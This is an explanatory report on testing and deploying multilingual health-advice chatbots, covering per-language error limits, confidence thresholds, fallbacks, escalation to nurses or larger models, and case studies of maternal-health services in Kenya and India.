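Testing 300 answers in each language works only if the developer also reports the results for each language separately. If four languages had no dangerous errors and the fifth had 15, the fifth language's rate would be 5%, but the combined rate would be only 1%.

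The 300 questions also have to differ from one another. Six wordings of one question are useful for testing consistency, but they don't count as six independent questions, because a model that lacks the relevant fact will probably get all six wrong. Once a developer has used a set of questions to fix the chatbot, the final test needs new ones.

### Launch thresholds and WHO guidance

A developer should decide before the test what result would stop a launch, because a bad result is tempting to excuse afterwards. The table lists suggested limits for a service that gives advice directly to the public. These limits are a matter of judgment, and the service has to meet them separately in each language.

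| Problem | Highest acceptable rate | Test result that would meet the limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that could cause death, lasting injury or the loss of a home or livelihood | 1% of answers to high-risk questions | None in 300 answers, or one in 473 |
| An emergency that the service does not recognize | 5% of emergencies | None missed in 59, or one in 93 |
| A serious error from which the user can recover | 5% of answers | At most 8 in 300 answers |
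| A needless urgent referral | Depends on how many extra patients local clinics can see | Measured on ordinary messages |

A service that fails on one kind of question in a language could still launch in that language for other kinds. For example, it might answer questions about nutrition in Assamese but send those about medicines to a nurse.

These limits are strict compared with published results. The maternal health chatbot missed 12 of 90 urgent cases, so it would fail the second limit, and 59 graded answers are too few to meet the first. In the Kenyan clinics, reviewers found a major safety concern in the model's advice in 2.5% of visits, but the clinicians' first notes contained a safety risk far more often. A looser limit may be reasonable for a tool that advises trained staff, if the developer also measures how often those staff act on its mistakes.

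The World Health Organization (WHO) offers more principles than numbers. In May 2023, it proposed measuring clear evidence of benefit before language models are widely used in routine health care. Its January 2024 guidance on models that can handle text, images and other data has over 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and others, according to a WHO news release (2024). As the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* explains, the guidance makes governments mainly responsible for setting standards. It also recommends independent audits after release, with results split by type of user.

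Separate results for each language fit that request well. The guidance does not appear to set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test answers, so developers who follow it still have to choose both. WHO also calls for evidence of benefit, which error limits cannot provide, because a chatbot could meet every limit in the table without making anyone healthier.

WHO's own chatbot falls well short of this standard. In April 2024, WHO released SARAH, an early prototype that gives health information in eight languages, with a warning that its answers "may not always be accurate", as Fortune (2024) reported. Users can't tell from the warning whether the chatbot makes more errors in one language than in another.

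### Does testing keep help from people who need it?

Each month of testing leaves people who have nobody to ask without the service. This is a serious drawback and one reason to follow the AIEP farm projects' advice to deploy early. Waiting also may not protect people from bad advice, since many already ask health questions of general chatbots that nobody has tested in their language.

The tests above need not take long. At five minutes per answer, an expert can grade 300 answers in 25 hours. If two experts grade every answer and each receives $9.17 per answer, as raters did in the Rwandan study, grading costs about $5,500 per language. Finding the experts and collecting the questions will probably take longer than the grading. The benefit of launching sooner is also uncertain, because the large Kenyan trial found no clear improvement in patients' health.

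A supervised pilot removes much of the conflict, because people get help while the test continues. At first, an expert can approve each answer before the user sees it. If few answers need changes, the expert can switch to checking them after users have seen them, on the same day, as in PATH's Nigerian trial. A pilot that collects health data may also count as research, so the developer should ask early whether it needs approval. In September, WHO (2026) published recommendations on the ethics review and oversight of AI-related health research.

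A pilot can't replace the earlier tests, because emergencies are too rare. If 4 messages in 781 are urgent, as the maternal health chatbot's fixed replies suggest, it would take about 11,500 messages to see 59 emergencies. A developer who skipped the constructed cases would also be testing the chatbot's emergency responses for the first time on people who needed urgent help.

The argument for launching early is strongest for low-risk questions, and for languages with so few experts that grading 300 answers could take months. In these cases, a developer could start the pilot after a smaller test and have a person approve every answer until enough answers have been graded. The argument is weakest for a service that would give unchecked advice on doses, emergencies or legal deadlines to people who cannot get a second opinion.

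## What should the service do when it may be wrong?

When an answer may be wrong, a service can ask for a missing detail, send a message that experts wrote in advance, or pass the question to a nurse. These options are better than sending the answer anyway or saying nothing, but something has to trigger them, and a confident error gives no warning. The service therefore also needs people to check a sample of the answers it did not flag.

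### Seven fallbacks

| Fallback | When to use it | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | The answer depends on a detail the user left out | An extra message and a delay | The user doesn't reply, or an emergency has to wait |
| Send an expert-written message | The question matches a known topic or danger sign | Experts have to write and update it in every language | The software picks the message for a different topic |
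| Answer only from vetted text | The service has documents on the question | More questions go unanswered | The text is wrong, out of date or about something else |
| Pass the question to a stronger model | The first model has low confidence, and the stronger one does better in that language | A higher price per answer | The first model is confidently wrong, so it keeps the question |
| Pass the question to a person | The message may be urgent, or the user is unhappy with the answer | Staff time | The queue is too long, or nobody on duty speaks the language |
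| Offer another language | The model does badly in the user's language, and the user knows another | Users who speak only one language get nothing | The user agrees but misunderstands the answer |
| Decline | No other fallback is available | The user leaves without help | The user asks somewhere less safe, or waits |

A service should look for danger signs first, because several of the other steps take time. For example, it may need to ask a child's age, since a fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child, and the parent may take hours to reply. *Script Gap* (2025), a study of how models sort Indian maternal health messages by urgency, allows the model to label a message "insufficient information" but requires it to choose "emergency" if it is unsure which of the two applies. A service could follow the same rule by sending the urgent advice first and asking for details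 afterwards.

Expert-written messages work best when they are specific. The chatbot in *MATRI* has separate emergency messages for medical problems, mental health crises and domestic violence. If a service answers only from vetted text, a language error can lead to an "I don't know" instead of a wrong answer, as it mostly did in the Rajasthan trial, but users then get fewer answers.

Passing questions to a person is the most expensive option. In the Rwandan study, a clinician's answer cost hundreds of times as much as a model's. Most services can afford this only for a small share of messages, so they need a good way to choose which ones.

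### Coverage and risk

Answering only above a confidence threshold is also called selective answering. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = answers sent / questions asked

risk = wrong answers sent / answers sent

Raising the threshold usually lowers both. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets the acceptable risk at 10%. That would be high for health advice, so the example below uses 5%.

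Suppose a service tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions in English and 1,000 in Hausa, with these invented results:

| Model's confidence | English answers | Wrong | Hausa answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| 80% to 94% | 300 | 30 | 300 | 90 |
| Below 80% | 200 | 60 | 500 | 250 |

With a threshold of 80%, the service would send 800 English answers, 40 of them wrong, which just meets the limit. It would also send 500 Hausa answers, 100 of them wrong. If nine in ten users write in English, the combined risk is 6%, and a developer who looked only at that figure could easily miss the problem in Hausa.

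| Threshold | English coverage | English risk | Hausa coverage | Hausa risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for both | 80% | 5% | 50% | 20% |
| 95% for both | 50% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% for English, 95% for Hausa | 80% | 5% | 20% | 5% |

Separate thresholds bring the risk in Hausa down to 5% without withholding more answers in English. But four in five Hausa questions now need a fallback, compared with one in five English questions. The service also withholds 460 Hausa answers that were right. If nurses handle the withheld questions, the service needs four times as much nursing time per question in Hausa as in English.

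*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends a separate human review budget for each language. If a service has to withhold many answers in one language, it should collect more training data in that language instead of lowering the confidence threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each language depends on software that detects the user's language, and this software is less reliable for low-resource languages.

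Software can meet its accuracy target on average and still miss it in one language. In a study cited by Yao and colleagues, Vangala and Navya (2026) tested software that sorts African-language texts and lists one or more possible labels for each. The list was supposed to include the right label 90% of the time. With one threshold for all languages, it met that target on average but included the right label only 77.5% of the time in Somali. Setting a separate threshold for each language fixed this with just 100 to 200 labeled examples per language. A service that needs strong evidence of a low error rate will usually need more examples, as explained in the section on confidence.

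### Passing questions to a larger model

Passing doubtful questions to a larger model costs much less than passing them to staff. But it helps only if the smaller model has low confidence in the wrong answers that the larger model would correct. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, from October 2026, tested this with three families of open-weight models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Each family had a small model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a larger one with 3 to 4 billion.

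The small model first answered every multiple-choice question. The software then measured the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options and passed on the half of the questions with the smallest gaps.

For reading comprehension, this gave 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points more accuracy than passing on a random half, and for sorting texts by topic, 2.5 to 5.6 points more. But for academic knowledge and reasoning, two of the three families gained nothing and the third gained about 1 point. Even among the fifth of these questions on which the small models were most confident, they got 63% to 86% wrong.

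Health and legal questions are probably more like the knowledge test than the topic test, so this is a serious weakness for an advice service. The larger models were weak too, answering only 24% to 29% of the knowledge questions correctly. A leading commercial model would correct many more errors, but only on questions the small model passed to it.

Passing many questions to the larger model also greatly reduces the time saved, because the small model has to run first. Passing on a quarter of the questions cut processing time by 28% to 58% compared with using the larger model for everything, while passing on half cut it by only 1% to 32%.

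The software ranked the questions from all four languages together, so it passed on a larger share in some languages than in others. The largest gap was with Qwen3 on reading comprehension, where the software passed on 28% of English questions and 59% of Hindi ones. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model family and test. "Equal shares" means passing on half the questions in each language.

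| Language | Questions passed on | Accuracy, one ranking | Accuracy, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

The single ranking lowered accuracy in English by about 1.4 points and raised it slightly in the other languages. English got the least help from the larger model in five of the nine combinations, Bangla in three and Urdu in one, so the ranking does not consistently disadvantage languages with less data. But English remained 9 to 13 points more accurate than the others even with less help. Giving each language an equal share of the larger model's time made little difference to overall accuracy and often did not narrow the gap between languages. A developer should therefore check each language's final accuracy as well as its share.

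### PROMPTS in Kenya

PROMPTS, a text message service for pregnant women and new mothers, is one of the largest to combine automatic answers with nurses. The nonprofit Jacaranda Health built it to send reminders but accidentally left replies switched on, and women began asking questions. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), the service now receives about 15,000 questions a day, in English, Swahili and Sheng, from patients of public clinics in 24 Kenyan counties. It is free and works on any basic phone. Jacaranda has also built versions in Twi and Hausa.

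Zhang, Guo and colleagues, in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, describe the version that Jacaranda introduced in 2022. The software sorted each message into one of 58 topics, such as headaches. If its confidence was above 75%, it sent a fixed reply that clinicians had checked, with separate replies for pregnant women and those who had given birth. It then asked the woman whether the reply had answered her question. If she said no or didn't respond, the software alerted the helpdesk.

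In 2024, Jacaranda added a Swahili language model called UlizaLlama. Alramamneh reports in *Technology in support of maternity* that a person still takes over if the mother is not satisfied. At the time, Jacaranda estimated that the program made errors in 30% of cases.

The software flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent and sends them straight to a special queue, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and call her. NPR reports that 18 nurses answer and audit messages around the clock.

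Seven percent of 15,000 is 1,050 flagged messages a day. If each of the 18 nurses works five eight-hour shifts a week, about 13 are on duty on an average day, and each has about 81 flagged messages, or one every 6 minutes.

The nurses also handle non-urgent questions that the software can't answer. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* that the software handled about 86% of messages. An undated account from the Rockefeller Foundation puts the figure at about 70%. The table applies these shares to the current number of questions.

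| Messages that go to nurses | Per day | Per nurse on duty | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (flagged as urgent) | 1,050 | 81 | 6 minutes |
| 14% | 2,100 | 162 | 3 minutes |
| 30% | 4,500 | 346 | 1.4 minutes |

Three minutes is enough for a short text but barely enough if many women need a call. At 1.4 minutes, nurses would struggle to call anyone. Jacaranda can't easily make the system more cautious, because flagging 14% of messages instead of 7% would add another 1,050 urgent cases a day.

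PROMPTS is cheap because it uses few nurses. According to the Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health*, it costs about $2.50 per mother, less than a single answer from a clinician cost in the Rwandan study.

### The urgent messages that nobody flags

The nurses' quick response protects only the women whose messages the software flags. If the software mistakes an urgent message for a routine one, the woman gets an automatic reply, and a nurse sees the message only if the woman is dissatisfied or the message turns up in an audit.

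One of the helpdesk's cases shows why user dissatisfaction is a weak safeguard against wrong answers. A woman seven months pregnant had been bleeding heavily for three days and told the support worker who called her, "I thought it was normal!" If the software had sent her a reassuring reply about light bleeding and asked whether it answered her question, she would probably have said yes, and under the 2022 design that would have closed the case.

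Jacaranda does not appear to have published the share of urgent messages that the software misses. The published accuracy figures cover all topics together, including routine ones:

- Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 77.5% for the 2022 model, averaged over all 58 topics.
- Jacaranda Health's *Triaging High Volume Code Mixed Maternal Healthcare Queries in Low Resource Settings* (2023) reports 84% for a later version.

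Neither figure can be turned into a rate of missed emergencies. If the software files a message about heavy bleeding under another urgent topic, it has made an error, but a nurse will still see the message, whereas the woman may get no help if it is filed under nutrition. NPR quotes a policy researcher who asks whether anyone would catch an urgent message treated as routine, and how quickly, but the article gives no figure for either.

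The randomized trial doesn't settle the question either. Vatsa and colleagues recruited 6,139 women at 40 health facilities and offered PROMPTS at some of them. PROMPTS slightly improved women's knowledge, preparation for birth and routine care, but had no statistically significant effect on whether they sought care for danger signs. Jacaranda Health itself, however, claims that its users are 3.51 times as likely to seek such care. The trial is stronger evidence, although it relied on what women reported, was too small to detect effects on health, and took place in 2021 and 2022, before the current software was in use.

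### Published figures from India

The most useful published figures on missed emergencies come from Noora Health, a nonprofit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp in India. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compares Noora's old and new triage software on 427 real messages that clinicians had labeled, 147 of them as emergencies.

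The old software gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked whether each message was an emergency. It caught 56.5% of the emergencies. The new software first translates the message into English. A language model then picks out the symptoms, using a list in which clinicians matched 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. Finally, ordinary software applies the clinicians' 231 rules. Under one rule, burning urination during pregnancy is an emergency if the woman also has a fever.

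The new system caught 81.0% of the emergencies and missed 28 of the 147. A language model that had the clinicians' written rules and made the decision itself caught 83.7%, so most of the improvement came from writing down the rules. The share of emergencies the new system caught ranged from 73% in Punjabi to 87% in Telugu, with 77% in English, but the test had only 11 to 45 emergencies in each language, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

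A missed flag is less dangerous at Noora than at PROMPTS. Noora's nurses answer the routine questions too, so they will still read an unflagged emergency, though possibly late. At PROMPTS, the software answers most unflagged messages itself.

If four in five of the 1,050 messages that PROMPTS flags each day are urgent, and its software misses the same share of urgent messages as Noora's, it would flag 840 urgent messages a day and miss about 200. The true number missed could be much lower or higher, because the two services have different users and define emergencies differently. Jacaranda could estimate this number by having nurses read a random sample of unflagged messages.

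### Checks after launch

Audits should focus on answers that nobody has questioned. In the example above, about 1.4% of unflagged messages would be urgent, so a random sample of 300 would contain about four. As in the launch tests, each language needs a large enough sample of its own.

Auditors can find more errors by also checking extra messages from the topics where errors are likely. In Jacaranda's data, vague messages mostly fell under two catch-all topics, general pregnancy questions and general baby questions. These messages could easily include an emergency described unclearly. The service should report the extra checks separately, because including them would make the overall error rate look too high.

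Reports from users and staff are cheaper but miss more errors. Since June 2026, Noora's new software has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as false alarms and reported no increase in missed emergencies. But in the test, where clinicians had time to label each message carefully, 38% of the flags were false alarms. Live messages may be easier to sort, or busy nurses may leave many errors unmarked. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses make mistakes under time pressure, and Noora is setting up checks on the nurses' corrections.

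A report is most useful if staff can trace the error to its cause. In one of Noora's cases, a pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure had risen to 167. The software detected severe high blood pressure but did not flag the message, because the rule covered only women already registered as high-risk. The clinicians could fix this by widening the rule. If the software had identified the symptoms wrongly, they would have needed the technical team's help. Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch.

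Noora's clinicians can add a rule without repeating the full evaluation, which makes corrections faster. But a new rule can cause false alarms. One did because it treated any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency. Rerunning the rules on stored messages would take little time and would show which decisions had changed.

When the model changes, the developer should repeat the launch tests in every language and set the confidence thresholds again, because a threshold that suits one model may be too low for the next. The same applies to new speech recognition or translation software. If a provider updates its models without notice, the service should use a fixed version where it can and run a small set of test questions every week.

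### When to withdraw a language

A service should decide before launch what would make it stop generating answers in a language. The limits below are suggestions for high-risk questions, such as those about doses, danger signs or legal deadlines. They are based on the 1% limit on dangerous errors from the previous section.

| Dangerous errors in 300 audited answers | What the service does in that language |
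|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Continues, and corrects the cause of each error |
| 3 to 6 | Has a person approve every high-risk answer until a new sample has fewer errors |
| 7 or more | Stops generating answers to high-risk questions |

If the true error rate were 0.3%, about 6% of audits would find three or more errors by chance, so a good service would rarely face extra checks without cause. Audits would find seven or more errors only about 3% of the time at a true rate of 1%, but about 80% of the time at a true rate of 3%.

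The service should sometimes stop answering without waiting for an audit. If an answer contributes to a death or a serious injury, the service should stop generating answers on that topic in every language until staff have found the cause. It should also stop answering high-risk questions in a language if no one who speaks it is available to take over.

A service that withdraws generated answers can still send users expert-written messages and, for urgent problems, give them a number to call. It should tell users about the change in their own language, because someone who doesn't know may keep waiting for a reply.

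### Does declining send users somewhere worse?

If the service doesn't answer, there is a real risk that users will turn to a general chatbot that has no nurses, vetted documents or local emergency numbers. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested ChatGPT Health on 60 patient scenarios written by doctors. It underestimated the urgency of more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. It often mentioned the dangerous finding in its explanation but still reassured the patient.

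Real users may fare worse than tests with doctor-written scenarios suggest, because doctors include relevant details that users may leave out. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* notes that the accuracy of a model's advice depends heavily on the information the model gets.

But the objection doesn't justify sending an answer that is probably wrong. In the Hausa example, 340 of the 800 withheld answers were wrong. The Rajasthan trial suggests that users may also trust these answers more than a general chatbot's if the service carries the name of a hospital or ministry.

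A general chatbot may give a better answer than a service that runs a small model. In the Hausa study by Gabriel and colleagues, Gemini answered well when the small models did not. In such a language, the service should pass the question to the stronger model rather than send the user elsewhere, so that the service can still check for danger signs and involve a nurse. In a language such as Wolof, where leading models have also done badly, the service needs expert-written messages or staff, because sending users elsewhere would not solve the problem.

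The objection also depends on users being able to reach another chatbot. Many women use PROMPTS because they have no smartphone or internet access. If PROMPTS declined to answer, they might ask a relative, travel to a clinic or wait. None of the studies here seems to have measured what patients do after a chatbot declines to answer, so a service should call some patients back to find out.

When the service refuses to answer, it can still tell the user what to do next. If it says only "I can't answer that", a mother with a feverish newborn has to decide for herself. A better reply would say that the service can't judge the baby's condition, that a fever in a newborn needs care now, and where the nearest open clinic is. An expert can write this message once for each language, so it doesn't depend on how well the model writes that language.
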